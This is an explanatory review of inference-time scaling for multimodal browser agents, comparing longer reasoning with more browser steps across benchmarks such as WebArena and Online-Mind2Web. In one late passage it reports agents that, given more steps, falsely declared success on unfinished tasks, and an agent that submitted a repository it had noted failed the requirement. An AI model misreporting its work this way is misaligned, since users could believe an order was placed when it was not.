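# Inference-time scaling for multimodal web agents

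## Browser tasks, agents and what extra inference compute means

A web agent is software that uses an AI model to operate a web browser for a person. The person writes an instruction, such as to buy something or change a setting, and the model reads pages, clicks, types and scrolls until it completes the task or stops without finishing. A multimodal web agent processes the page at least partly as an image.

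Inference-time scaling, also known as test-time scaling, means using more computation while a trained model works on a task, without changing its weights. For a model that answers a question in one step, that mostly means longer reasoning or more samples. A browser agent can use extra computation in more ways because it acts many times and the website responds each time. It also has more ways to do damage, since some clicks cannot be undone.

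### One shopping task, step by step

*VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024), a set of test tasks for agents, includes the instruction "Buy the least expensive red blanket from the 'Blankets & Throws' category." The browser starts on a working copy of an online shop. A plausible route takes ten steps: open the category, sort by price, scroll down, go to the second page of results, open the first blanket that looks red, select the red version, add it to the basket, go to the checkout, confirm the address, and place the order. The agent then issues a stop command.

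At each step, the agent receives the current page, the model writes its reasoning (chain-of-thought) and names an action, and software carries out that action in the browser and returns the new page. The whole sequence of steps is called a trajectory, or attempt. In the setup that *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses for live websites, an attempt ends when the agent declares itself done, when it runs out of steps, or when the browser or site breaks.

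Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, an earlier benchmark on which VisualWebArena builds, describe the cycle with a few formal objects:

- The state, s, is everything true of the browser and the website at that moment, including the contents of the basket and the shop's database.
- An observation, o, is the part that reaches the agent: the address, the open tabs and the content of the current page.
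- An action, a, comes from a short menu of clicking, hovering, typing, pressing keys, scrolling, switching tabs, going to an address, going back, and stopping with or without an answer.
- The transition function, T, gives the next state from the current state and the action.

The reward is a number that a grading program assigns at the end of a task. In VisualWebArena, it is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. For the blanket task, the program opens the latest order on the account and checks for a specific product code and the word "Red". An agent that puts the right blanket in the basket but doesn't order it scores 0.

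*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) writes the agent's choice of action as aₜ = M(cₜ), where M is the model and the context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ, I) holds the past observations and actions, the current observation and the instruction I. The formula doesn't include the state because the agent never sees it, which makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

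Some of the information the agent can't see is on another page. For example, the cheapest red blanket may be on page three of the results. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) gives the site's private database entries as an example of information the agent can't access at all. If the order button fails silently, the page may look much as it did before, without any sign that the order wasn't placed.

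An agent therefore has to remember what it has seen, and this memory takes up space in the model's input, which is measured in tokens (small chunks of text or image). According to Yang and colleagues, a 30-step attempt that keeps every screenshot can overflow an input limit of 64,000 tokens. They found that their agent did well with only the latest screenshot, provided that it kept the full text of its earlier reasoning and of the browser's feedback. The agent described by He and colleagues keeps the three most recent observations and all the thoughts and actions. Designing even the simplest agent therefore involves choosing where to spend computation.

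### What the model receives

A model can receive a web page in several forms. The rawest is HTML, the page's source code. The accessibility tree, originally made for screen readers, is a condensed version that lists each relevant element's role, text and properties. In WebArena, each element also has a number, so the model can write "click [1582]" to press, for example, the button that adds an item to the basket.

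A screenshot shows what the accessibility tree leaves out, such as the colour of a blanket whose description never mentions red. But a screenshot doesn't number the page's elements, so the model needs a way to specify where to click. One solution, called Set-of-Marks, uses a script to outline every clickable element and print a number beside it. The other is to train the model to give coordinates, as Gupta, Wolters and colleagues (2026) do in *MolmoWeb*. Their agent sees only screenshots and a short text history. They justify this partly by pointing out that an accessibility tree can take tens of thousands of tokens per page.

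Koh and colleagues compared several formats for presenting web pages to an agent on VisualWebArena, using the GPT-4 models of the time. With the accessibility tree alone, GPT-4 completed 7.25% of tasks. Adding automatic captions for the images raised that to 12.75%, and also giving the screenshot to the vision model GPT-4V raised it to 15.05%. Replacing the tree with numbered marks raised it to 16.37%. This last gain came mostly from the forum site, which has crowded small images, and the marks made no real difference on the shopping site. These scores are very old for the field, but the comparison still matters when reading results on inference-time scaling, because two agents with the same model and the same number of steps may be working from quite different information.

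### How small errors add up

If each step of the blanket task succeeds independently with probability p, and one mistake ruins the attempt, then an attempt with n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) uses the example of p = 0.95, where a ten-step task succeeds about 60% of the time. At 17 steps, the success rate is about 42%.

Extra computation is appealing because of the same arithmetic. If using more of it at each step raised p from 0.95 to 0.97, the success rate on the 17-step task would rise from 42% to about 60%. At least over this range, a small improvement in p helps more on longer tasks.

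*On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (2024) measured how often a model predicted the correct action on tasks of different lengths. Single-step accuracy stayed about flat, between 64% and 71% for five- and six-step tasks, but the share of tasks with every step correct fell from 21.3% at five steps to 7.6% at six. Multiplying the step accuracies together gives 11–18% for five steps and 7–13% for six, so this simple model is only roughly right.

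The assumptions behind pⁿ are also questionable, and they could make the estimate too high or too low. An uncaught error becomes the starting point for later steps, as *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) notes, and an agent on the wrong page is more likely to go wrong again. But many mistakes are harmless if the agent notices them. If it opens the page for a blue blanket by mistake, it can click the back button. *GraphFlow* (2026), which is about automated clinical workflows, makes the general point that shared causes of failure and retries can leave the real success rate below or above pⁿ. For a web agent, much depends on which mistakes it can still repair, and it can't repair a misplaced order.

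### The benchmarks and their graders

Most experiments on web agents use a handful of benchmarks, some self-hosted and others run on live websites. WebArena is self-hosted, so researchers run their own copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site, a shop's administration panel and a map. Its 812 tasks come from 241 templates, so many differ only in a name or a product. If a task asks for information, the grader compares the agent's answer with a reference. It checks for an exact match, looks for required phrases, or has a language model judge whether the two mean the same thing. If a task asks for a change to the site, a program checks whether the change was made.

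VisualWebArena has 910 tasks, written to require looking at images, on a shop, a forum and a classified-ads site. The graders can ask an image model questions, such as whether the shirt on a wish list is green. In 46 of the tasks the goal is impossible, and the agent must say why. *VisualAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) took the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite from WebArena and adapted them for agents that see screenshots. It removed tasks that span several sites and repaired faulty conditions.

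WebVoyager (He et al.) tests agents on 643 tasks across 15 real websites. Real websites change, and only 22.3% of the tasks have a complete and stable reference answer, so people judge the attempts from the screenshots and actions. WebVoyager also tested GPT-4V as the judge, and it agreed with people 85.3% of the time. The tasks turned out to be rather easy. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) built a crude agent that searched Google and opened a result, and it solved 51% of a sample of the tasks.

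The same crude agent scored 22% on Online-Mind2Web, the replacement that Xue and colleagues propose. It has 300 tasks on 136 live websites, grouped by how many steps a person needs: 83 take up to five, 143 take six to ten, and 74 take eleven or more. Either people or an automatic judge called WebJudge can grade the attempts. WebJudge lists the task's requirements, picks out the relevant screenshots and then decides whether the attempt succeeded. It agrees with human graders about 85% of the time.

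*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) is a newer benchmark that returns to self-hosting. It has 300 tasks for 20 web applications, some of which involve audio or video. An attempt succeeds only if it meets every item on a written checklist. Programs check the items where possible, and a language model checks the rest. The benchmark also resets every application before each task. Earlier self-hosted benchmarks let changes carry over from one task to the next, which is especially a problem for research on repeated attempts. For example, an agent's second attempt to buy a blanket could start in a shop where it had already bought the blanket on its first attempt.

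All of these graders are oracles, the literature's term for checks that belong to the benchmark and that an agent in real use does not have. They can also be wrong. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) found successes that the benchmark's automatic grader had missed.

### How precise a success rate is

A success rate on a few hundred tasks is an estimate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the tasks as a random draw from a much larger pool. If each task scores 0 or 1, the standard error of the success rate p on n tasks is √(p(1−p)/n). A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of p.

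For success rates near 25%, the standard error is about 5.5 points for 62 tasks, 3 points for 200 and 1.4 points for 910. An agent that scores 25% on a 62-task subset could have a true rate from about 14% to 36%. The last column of the table gives the standard error for the full benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Sites | Grader | Standard error at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 812 | Self-hosted | Text matching, programs | 1.5 points |
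| VisualWebArena | 910 | 3 self-hosted | The same, plus image checks | 1.4 points |
| WebArena-Lite | 165 | Self-hosted | Text matching, programs | 3.4 points |
| WebVoyager | 643 | 15 live | People or GPT-4V | 1.7 points |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 136 live | People or WebJudge | 2.5 points |
| WebArena-Pro | 300 | 20 self-hosted | Checklist, programs, language model | 2.5 points |

These figures are probably too small for benchmarks that build tasks from templates. An agent that can buy one blanket can likely buy another, so tasks from the same template are not independent. Miller recommends computing the standard error over clusters of related questions, which tripled it on one reading-comprehension test. In the extreme case where all the tasks from a template succeed or fail together, VisualWebArena would have only 314 independent tasks, one per template, and the standard error would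 be about 2.4 points.

The difference between two agents' scores includes the noise in both. If each agent is tested on its own independent sample of 300 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points. The error is smaller if both agents attempt the same tasks and their results are compared task by task, because tasks that are hard for one agent tend to be hard for the other.

Part of the noise comes from the agent, which may succeed at a task in one run and fail at it in the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six coding agents ten times each and found that the score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Averaging several runs of each task reduces this noise, but not the noise that comes from having few tasks.

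### Where the computation can go

Within a step, the model can reason for longer before it clicks, or propose several candidate actions and choose among them. This helps when the hard part is telling a red blanket from an orange one, but it can't reveal what is on page three of the search results if the agent hasn't opened that page.

Interaction scaling means letting an agent take more steps, or training it to do so. *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks, doubled the limit for Claude Opus 4.6 from 100 steps to 200, and the share of tasks with a perfect score rose from 44.5% to 76.5%, a gain many times the standard error. On WebArena-Lite, Gan and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with a memory module, and by human review it completed 58 of the 165 tasks with a limit of 15 steps and 57 with a limit of 25. Extra steps appear to help when the limit is what stops the agent, but many of the failures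 that Gan and colleagues reviewed had other causes, such as scrolling back and forth in a loop.

An agent can also use extra compute to explore branches. It tries one action, returns the browser to the earlier state (backtracking) and tries another, while a value function estimates how promising each page is. Alternatively, the agent can run the whole task several times from the start, and the system submits the attempt that looks best. This method is called best-of-N, and its success rate is at most pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Both approaches cause problems when actions are hard to undo, such as placing an order, because five complete attempts to buy a blanket may produce five orders.

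Finally, a system can use computation to judge attempts. A verifier, usually another multimodal model, reads an attempt and gives a score or written feedback, without acting in the browser itself. Search and best-of-N depend on the verifier, and one that wrongly rejects good work can make an agent worse.

### Units of computation

Researchers measure extra inference compute in tokens, model calls, steps, waiting time or money, and the choice affects which method looks efficient. Steps are the easiest to count but the least comparable across agents. In OpenWebRL, a single step may contain several browser actions, such as clicking on a search box, typing and pressing Enter. In the tree-search agent of Koh and colleagues, the model generates 20 outputs at each step to find candidate actions.

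Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) show in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* that step counts can be a misleading measure of inference compute. On WebArena with Gemini 3 Flash, an agent with a workflow-memory module and a limit of 10 steps used about 99,000 tokens per task and succeeded on 39.3% of tasks. A plain agent with slightly trimmed page text used about 74,000 tokens per task, despite its higher limit of 15 steps, and succeeded on 44.8%. The figures are averages over three runs, and the token counts cover every model call, including the memory module's own.

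Total tokens are therefore the better default measure. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) also uses them, and reports that choosing each action by majority vote took about 460,000 tokens per task on WebArena-Lite and 888,000 on Online-Mind2Web.

Token counts are a poor measure of how long the user waits. Five attempts in parallel use five times as many tokens as one but may take hardly any longer, whereas a single attempt with five times the steps makes the user wait for every step. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) timed two desktop agents on the same task. One took 50 steps and over 40 minutes, and the other took 54 steps and almost twice as long. For the first agent, model calls for planning and for reflecting on progress accounted for 76% to 96% of the waiting time.

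Dollar cost depends on both the number of tokens and their price, so it changes whenever a provider changes its rates. It can still reveal waste. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran Claude Sonnet 4 on Online-Mind2Web with two agent programs. It reached 36.7% for $246 with SeeAct and 40.0% for $1,577 with Browser-Use. Browser-Use cost more than six times as much for a gain of 3.3 percentage points, and on this benchmark a difference of that size between two single runs could easily be chance.

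## Longer reasoning before each action versus more actions

Within a single attempt, a web agent can use extra tokens to reason longer before each click or to make more clicks. *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai et al., 2025), the main paper in favor of interaction scaling, argues that making more clicks is often the better use.

### The argument, premise by premise

The argument rests on four premises:

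1. Web pages often hide what the agent needs to know, or change while it works.
2. Longer reasoning can't reveal hidden facts, because it only rearranges what the agent already has.
3. Another action can reveal them, because the browser returns a new page.
4. Agents often stop before they have used the steps available to them.

If all four hold, using a given number of tokens for extra steps should raise the success rate more than using them for longer reasoning. Shen and colleagues give the example of booking a hotel, where an agent that reasons at length about one listing may miss a better hotel it would have found by opening a few more.

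Whether the first premise holds depends on the task. It holds when the agent is looking for a blanket on a results page it hasn't opened, but not when every candidate is already on the screen.

Reasoning adds no information about the website's state beyond what is in the model's context, because the model observes nothing new while it reasons. Formally, I(sₜ; rₜ | cₜ) = 0, where sₜ is the state of the website, rₜ is the reasoning, cₜ is the context, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. But reasoning can still help the model use the information it has. A model that overlooks the "sort by price" menu in a long accessibility tree could gain a lot from a second look. The context also leaves out most old screenshots, so the agent's notes about them may be its only record of them.

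The third premise fails when the action leads to nothing new, as when an agent scrolls up and down the same page. The fourth is a claim about particular agents, and only an experiment can settle it.

### The experiment on 62 WebArena tasks

Shen and colleagues drew 62 tasks at random from WebArena and kept the other 750 for training. Their agent was Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model from Google. It received the accessibility tree and a screenshot with numbered marks, and it kept its three latest observations and all its past actions. They limited the agent to 30 steps, though most tasks need about six.

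The agent succeeded on 14.8% of tasks when prompted only for an action and on 23.8% when prompted to write a reasoning trace first (both averaged over three runs). A much longer prompt included instructions to summarise the page, keep a checklist of subtasks, verify inputs, consider going back, and weigh several candidate actions. With it, the agent succeeded on 23.3% of tasks, no better than with the simple reasoning prompt.

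Starting from the agent that reasons briefly, they then compared three ways to use more tokens:

- **Budget forcing.** After the model has written its reasoning, the software adds a phrase such as "Wait, let me think deeper" and the model continues before it acts. They tried one to four such phrases per step.
- **Per-step voting.** The model proposes three, five or seven actions at each step, and the agent takes the most common one.
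- **Check again.** When the agent declares the task finished, a new prompt asks it to look at the page and reconsider. It can confirm its answer, change it, or go back to browsing. They repeated this prompt several times in some runs.

The table gives the results when they applied each method once.

| Method | Success on 62 tasks |
|---|---|
| Action only | 14.8% |
| Brief reasoning (baseline) | 23.8% |
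| Budget forcing | 24.8% |
| Per-step voting | 25.0% |
| Check again | 26.1% |
| Check again and budget forcing | 26.3% |
| Check again and per-step voting | 27.4% |

The methods' results differed more at larger token budgets. Repeated checking reached 28% or more, budget forcing levelled off near 26%, and voting used the most tokens for the smallest gain.

With a test this small, these differences can't establish the ranking of the three methods. Each task is worth 1.6 percentage points, so the gap between 26% and 28% is about one task. The gain from repeated checking, from 23.8% to 28%, is fewer than three tasks and smaller than the 5.5-point standard error of a single score. Comparing the methods on the same tasks helps, but not enough. If checking changed the outcome of six tasks in a single run, the standard error of the difference would still be about 4 points. Averaging over three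 runs reduces this error somewhat.

The 9-point gain from brief reasoning is better supported. It amounts to five or six tasks, which would still be unconvincing alone, but a larger experiment on another benchmark showed an effect in the same direction.

### What the check-again prompt tests

Even if the gain from checking is real, it isn't clear that new information caused it. Shen and colleagues describe an agent that was asked to change an address. It found the right address already displayed in the address book and stopped. After the extra prompt, it concluded that the task required it to change the address, and it went to click the edit button. The instruction and the page already contained everything it needed for that correction, so the extra prompt helped by making it reason again at a useful moment.

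The agent changed its action about 25% of the time after a first re-check, compared with 15% under budget forcing. These rates are not directly comparable because budget forcing applies at every step, while the re-check applies only when the agent tries to stop. If 15% is the rate per step, a six-step attempt would include about one changed action, far more than the re-check produces. Most of the changes under budget forcing only reordered subtasks, whereas the re-check comes at the point where a wrong decision ends the attempt.

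The timing also explains some of the difference in compute. Budget forcing lengthens the reasoning at every step, including easy ones like opening a menu. A check that confirms the answer adds one model call.

### Why too many re-checks hurt

Shen and colleagues found that success eventually fell as they added more checks, particularly on the map site. They saw the agent become confused and replace correct answers with wrong ones.

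A small calculation shows when to expect this. Suppose that a share s of attempts is correct when the agent first stops. A re-check repairs a fraction f of the wrong ones and spoils a fraction b of the correct ones. The new success rate is

s′ = s(1 − b) + (1 − s)f,

so the check helps only if (1 − s)f is greater than sb. To go from 23.8% to 26.1% while spoiling one correct answer in ten, a check would have to repair about 6% of the failures. That isn't much to ask, because a weak agent has many failures to repair. With the same two rates, an agent that starts at 70% would drop to about 65%.

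Repeating the check makes the trade worse. The agent fixes the easy mistakes first, so f probably shrinks with each check, while every further prompt could lead the agent to abandon a correct answer. The fractions here are illustrative, since Shen and colleagues don't report them.

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same pattern outside the browser. Its method replaces an agent's attempt to stop with an instruction to continue. Most agents improved at first, then levelled off or got worse, and some got worse from the start. One cause was the growing history, which interfered with the agents' original reasoning and made them lose answers they had already got right.

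### Reasoning can lead to more actions

Thinking and acting are also hard to separate. *WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao et al., 2025) compared prompts with and without a thinking format on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, using agents that read HTML without screenshots. The thinking format raised the success rate of OpenAI's o4-mini from 15.9% to 36.9%, a gain of 21 points and more than four times the standard error.

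But the replies hardly got longer, averaging 56 tokens without the format and 57 with it. Instead, the number of interactions per task doubled from 5 to 10. The same pattern appeared in two small open models, at much lower success rates. Qwen2.5-3B went from 6 interactions to 17 as its success rate rose from 3.2% to 6.1%, and Llama 3.1 8B went from 7 to 11 as its success rate rose from 4.8% to 8.5%.

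Wei and colleagues take this as evidence for scaling interactions rather than the length of each reply. That seems to describe token use correctly, although o4-mini also reasons in hidden tokens that a count of 57 probably leaves out. But the cause was a prompt about thinking. A little explicit reasoning seems to have stopped the agents from giving up early, which led to the additional steps. Crediting the whole gain in an experiment to either thinking or acting would miss this link.

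### Training with a growing step limit

An agent can't learn when to explore and when to finish from a prompt at the end of an attempt, so Shen and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to use longer attempts. They call their method test-time interaction (TTI).

The underlying training procedure is simple. The agent attempts many tasks, a judge discards the failures, and the model learns to imitate its own successes. In symbols, training maximises

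E[ 1(R = 1) · Σₜ log π(aₜ | o≤ₜ, task) ],

where π is the agent's policy, meaning the probability it gives to each action, and 1(R = 1) equals 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failure.

The step limit h determines which attempts can succeed. With a limit of 5, the agent learned quickly but only from short successes. Its performance later fell, and at test time it often stopped too early even when it had many steps left. With a limit of 20, it was hard to tell which actions deserved credit for a success. The formula rewards every action in a successful attempt, including pointless ones, and early in training the agent learned to treat going back and trying random links as good moves.

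TTI starts with a short limit and raises it. Shen and colleagues tried two schedules for training round i:

- additive: hᵢ = clip(h_min + i, h_max), which gives 10, 11, 12, 13 and so on
- multiplicative: hᵢ = clip(h_min · i, h_max), which gives 10, 20, 30, 30 and so on

Here h_min is 10, h_max is 30, and "clip" caps the result at h_max. The count i starts at 0 in the additive schedule and at 1 in the multiplicative one. On the small WebArena test, the multiplicative schedule scored 32.3% and the additive one 29.5%. The difference was again under two tasks, but the larger runs used the multiplicative schedule.

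Those runs used generated practice tasks, 128,000 on real websites and 11,000 for WebArena's sites. A larger Gemma model judged the attempts, and its verdicts matched those of WebArena's grader 88.9% of the time. The agents were then tested on 427 WebVoyager tasks and all 812 WebArena tasks.

| Training | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Fixed limit of 10 steps | 59.1% | 23.8% |
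| Fixed limit of 30 steps | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Limit growing from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

Training with a fixed limit of 30 steps left the agent at 45.2% on WebVoyager, about 10 points below its score with no training, a gap of roughly three standard errors. The agent drifted into aimless exploration. Training with a limit that grew over time scored 19.6 points higher than the fixed limit, far more than the variation expected from the choice of tasks.

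Its lead over the fixed limit of 10 is less certain. If the samples were independent, the 5.7-point lead on WebVoyager would be about 1.7 standard errors and the 2.3-point lead on WebArena about 1.1. Both agents attempted the same tasks, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise. But these standard errors don't include variation between training runs of the same recipe.

The averages also hide large differences between websites. On the recipe site Allrecipes, the agent with the growing limit scored 57.1%, compared with 25.7% for the agent with a fixed limit of 10. But the agent with the growing limit scored lower on Amazon (48.3% against 74.1%) and GitHub (45.2% against 70.9%). There are only about 33 tasks per site, but its attempts suggest a reason for the lower scores. On Amazon and GitHub, it sometimes left the site to search on Bing when it could have used the site's own filters,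 and the extra pages distracted it.

The opposite is true on Allrecipes. One task asked for the baking temperature of an apple pie recipe with at least four stars and 50 reviews. The agent opened a recipe and hit a pop-up it couldn't close, tried another that gave no temperature, then went back to the list and found one that fit the request. Earlier in training, it had kept returning to the first recipe. The argument for taking more actions is meant for tasks like this, where the answer is on another page and trying pages takes little effort and does no harm.

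As the limit grew, the agent took more steps, went back more often and wrote fewer tokens of reasoning per step. Its reasoning may have become too short. When asked for a GitHub repository from 2022, the agent found one from 2021, wrote that the date didn't meet the requirement, and submitted it anyway. Shen and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning at such steps could help. They also tried the check-again prompt on partly trained agents. The prompt still improved scores, but by less as training went on, as one would expect if the agent was learning not to stop too early.

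### OpenWebRL: more thought and fewer steps

By contrast, the agent trained with OpenWebRL, Yang and colleagues' training system, came to take fewer steps and write longer replies at each one. Over the first 80 rounds of training, the 4-billion-parameter agent went from 14.0 steps per task to 8.9, and the average length of an attempt fell from 10,900 tokens to 7,900.

Yang and colleagues searched the agent's reasoning on Online-Mind2Web for typical phrases to find out which replies had grown longer. Replies in which the agent summarised what it had already tried grew from 332 tokens to 542, and replies in which it diagnosed an obstacle, such as a CAPTCHA or a blocked page, grew from 273 to 440. Both kinds also became more common, with diagnoses of obstacles rising from 14.2% of steps to 23.7%. Replies that matched none of the patterns grew only from 282 to 325 tokens. Phrase matching is crude,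 but the difference is large enough to suggest that the agent learned to think longer mainly when it had run into trouble.

Both agents improved, but Shen and colleagues' agent learned to take more actions with less thinking per step, while OpenWebRL's learned the opposite. Their starting points probably explain much of the difference. Shen and colleagues started with Gemma 3 12B, which tended to stop too early. OpenWebRL started with a model that had already been trained to reason at length and was using 14 steps per task. Its training also limited attempts to 15 steps for the first 90 rounds and gave no reward to those that ran out of steps, which encouraged the agent to finish quickly.

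Past reasoning was even more valuable than one would expect from the growth in reply length. When Yang and colleagues trained a version that kept its latest screenshot but none of its earlier reasoning, success on Online-Mind2Web fell by 23.7 points, from 65.0% to 41.3%, or about six standard errors. It fell by 14.6 points on WebVoyager and by 8.6 on DeepShop, a set of 150 shopping tasks.

This weakens the premise that reasoning only rearranges information the agent already has. If the agent writes "the second blanket costs $18" in its reasoning, it doesn't have to look up the price again after the screenshot drops out of the context. Reasoning at step 4 may therefore help at step 12. Experiments that measure only whether longer reasoning changes the next action would miss that benefit.

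### A second test of the growing limit

OpenWebRL also increases its step limit during training, with 15 steps for 90 rounds and then 30 steps for another 50. Yang and colleagues compared this schedule with fixed limits and tested all the agents with up to 30 steps.

| Step limit in training | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70.6% | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| 15 | 70.1% | 65.0% | 63.3% |
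| 30 | 66.7% | 65.4% | 63.3% |
| 15, then 30 | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% |

The growing step limit scores highest in every column, but only its 7.4-point lead over the fixed limit of 30 on WebVoyager is clearly larger than the noise. On Online-Mind2Web and DeepShop, the fixed limits of 15 and 30 score within 2 points of it. A limit of 10 looks too short for those two benchmarks, whose tasks tend to take longer.

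A fixed limit of 30 therefore hurt performance slightly for OpenWebRL and severely for Shen and colleagues. One likely reason is the training method. OpenWebRL uses a version of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares several attempts at the same task. Attempt i, with reward Rᵢ, receives the advantage Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation), where the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group's rewards. Training then makes the actions in better-than-average attempts more likely and those in worse ones less likely. It therefore penalises wandering that ends in failure, whereas training an agent to imitate only successful attempts ignores such wandering.

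Yang and colleagues also tried training their own agent to imitate successful attempts. Its success rate on live sites declined throughout training and ended below 30%, while the GRPO agent passed 50%. These figures exclude attempts cut short by a website or browser failure. A growing step limit may therefore help partly because it compensates for the weakness of imitation, and it may help less with a better training method.

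### Raising the limit on a finished agent

Giving an unmodified agent more steps is much simpler. Let T be the step at which an attempt would succeed with no step limit. With a limit of L steps, the success rate is P(T ≤ L), and raising the limit from L₁ to L₂ adds P(L₁ < T ≤ L₂). The gain comes entirely from attempts that would have succeeded if the old limit hadn't stopped them.

Raising the step limit from 30 to 50 made little difference to OpenWebRL's 8-billion-parameter agent. Its success rate went from 73.8% to 74.6% on WebVoyager, from 67.0% to 69.7% on Online-Mind2Web, and from 65.3% to 63.3% on DeepShop, and the average rose from 68.7% to 69.2%. None of these changes exceeds the noise. The drop on DeepShop is three tasks, and a longer limit by itself can't turn an attempt that succeeds within 30 steps into a failure, so chance or changes in the live sites probably explain it.

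Gemini 3 Flash gained far more from a higher step limit than OpenWebRL's agent, which gained almost nothing on the same benchmarks despite a longer extension. Yang and colleagues reprint results from *MolmoWeb* in which Gemini read accessibility trees with a limit of either 30 or 100 steps. The higher limit raised its score from 74.4% to 85.6% on WebVoyager, from 34.8% to 44.8% on Online-Mind2Web, and from 45.1% to 55.3% on DeepShop. OpenWebRL had trained its agent to finish within 30 steps, and Gemini had no such training.

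Wei and colleagues also found that success rose steadily with the step limit, for prompted and trained agents alike. By contrast, *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026) raised the limit from 15 steps to 100 for models small enough to run on local hardware, and most improved little or not at all. Qwen3 improved somewhat up to 50 steps and hardly at all after that. The additional steps mainly changed how the agents failed. Fewer ran out of steps, and more declared success on tasks they hadn't completed. That may be worse for users, who could believe an order had been placed when it hadn't.

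*Search More, Think Less* (2026) varied the step limit from 50 to 300 for an agent that answers hard research questions with a search tool but doesn't operate a browser. The median length of successful attempts hardly changed. Most of the additional steps went to attempts that failed anyway, and the improvement in success came from a minority of difficult questions that needed a long search.

The number of steps an agent takes is a poor guide to how many it should be allowed. In *AssistantBench* (2024), an older test of time-consuming web tasks, accuracy was highest in attempts of around ten steps and close to zero in those with fewer than five or more than fifteen. Long attempts are often long because the task is hard or the agent is lost, so cutting them off at ten steps wouldn't make them succeed.

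Improving each step can also reduce the number of steps an agent needs. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) compares two generations of a research agent, each with 30 billion parameters. The newer one, which received additional training in planning, reasoning and summarising, performed 16.7% better on average over five benchmarks, with about 43% fewer rounds of interaction. The comparison shows that a long attempt can result from poor decisions, although it isn't an example of inference-time scaling because the two agents have different weights.

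### Overthinking

Longer reasoning can make an agent perform worse as well as waste tokens. *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) defines overthinking as favouring long internal reasoning over interaction with the environment. In its software-repair tasks, models with higher overthinking scores fixed fewer problems, and reasoning models overthought more than non-reasoning models.

Difficult problems could explain that correlation by causing both long reasoning and failure. But choosing the solution with the lower overthinking score improved performance by almost 30% and cut computing costs by 43%. Differences in difficulty can't explain this result, because the solutions compared were for the same problem. It still doesn't prove that the thinking caused the failures, because an agent that is already stuck may also think for longer.

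Reasoning most plausibly harms web agents by leading them to invent observations. *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025) found that reasoning models often planned several actions at once and imagined what the environment would return, instead of taking one action and checking the result. Among the tasks it covered, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 overthought most often in web shopping. If an agent imagines the price on the next page, its later reasoning relies on false information.

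These two papers are from early 2025, and the models they tested are several generations old. The mechanism could still matter for newer models, but the old rates of overthinking are weak evidence of how often newer models overthink.

### Training agents on long reasoning

Another approach is to train a web agent in advance to reason at length. Wei and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-3B. They had a stronger reasoning model write long chains of thought for a set of demonstrations, then trained the small model to imitate both the reasoning and the actions. The trained model succeeded on 24.5% of WebArena-Lite tasks, compared with 20.0% for a version trained to imitate the standard demonstrations.

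Wei and colleagues then trained both versions further by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts. The order reversed, with the version trained on standard demonstrations reaching 33.9% and the one trained on long reasoning 30.3%. They suspect that imitating long reasoning made the model's behaviour too rigid, so that it explored fewer strategies. But with 165 tasks, the gaps before and after reinforcement learning are each at most about one standard error, so the reversal may not be real.

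In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) trained agents on everything that a teacher agent wrote, including its reasoning, plans and notes to itself. Their benchmark presents three websites in six designs from different eras of the web. Training raised the success rate of Qwen-3 4B from 20.4% to 37.7%. This gain comes from both the new demonstrations and the reasoning in them, so the reasoning's contribution can't be determined from it. They included the notes because their tasks require the agent to remember information across steps, which fits the OpenWebRL result.

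### Thinking modes in newer models

Many current models let the user switch reasoning on or off, or set its level. Changing this setting tests the effect of reasoning more cleanly than changing the prompt, but few published comparisons involve a browser.

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, agent program and benchmark, covering web tasks, coding, science and customer service. Higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. This is evidence against a reliable benefit, but it doesn't show that more reasoning hurts. If effort made no difference, about 18 of the 36 would come out lower by chance, give or take 3, and ties would push the count up. For the Claude models, "high" meant a budget of only 4,096 reasoning tokens, so the comparison doesn't cover very long reasoning.

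Zhong, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *AgentWebBench*, found a more consistent advantage from thinking. They tested thinking and non-thinking versions of two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on web search and question answering. Thinking improved the results for both and reduced the number of malformed requests, but it used more tokens. The agents queried other agents that represent websites, so they never had to find a button on a screenshot. The finding supports thinking for planning searches and checking the format of requests, but doesn't show whether it helps with clicking.

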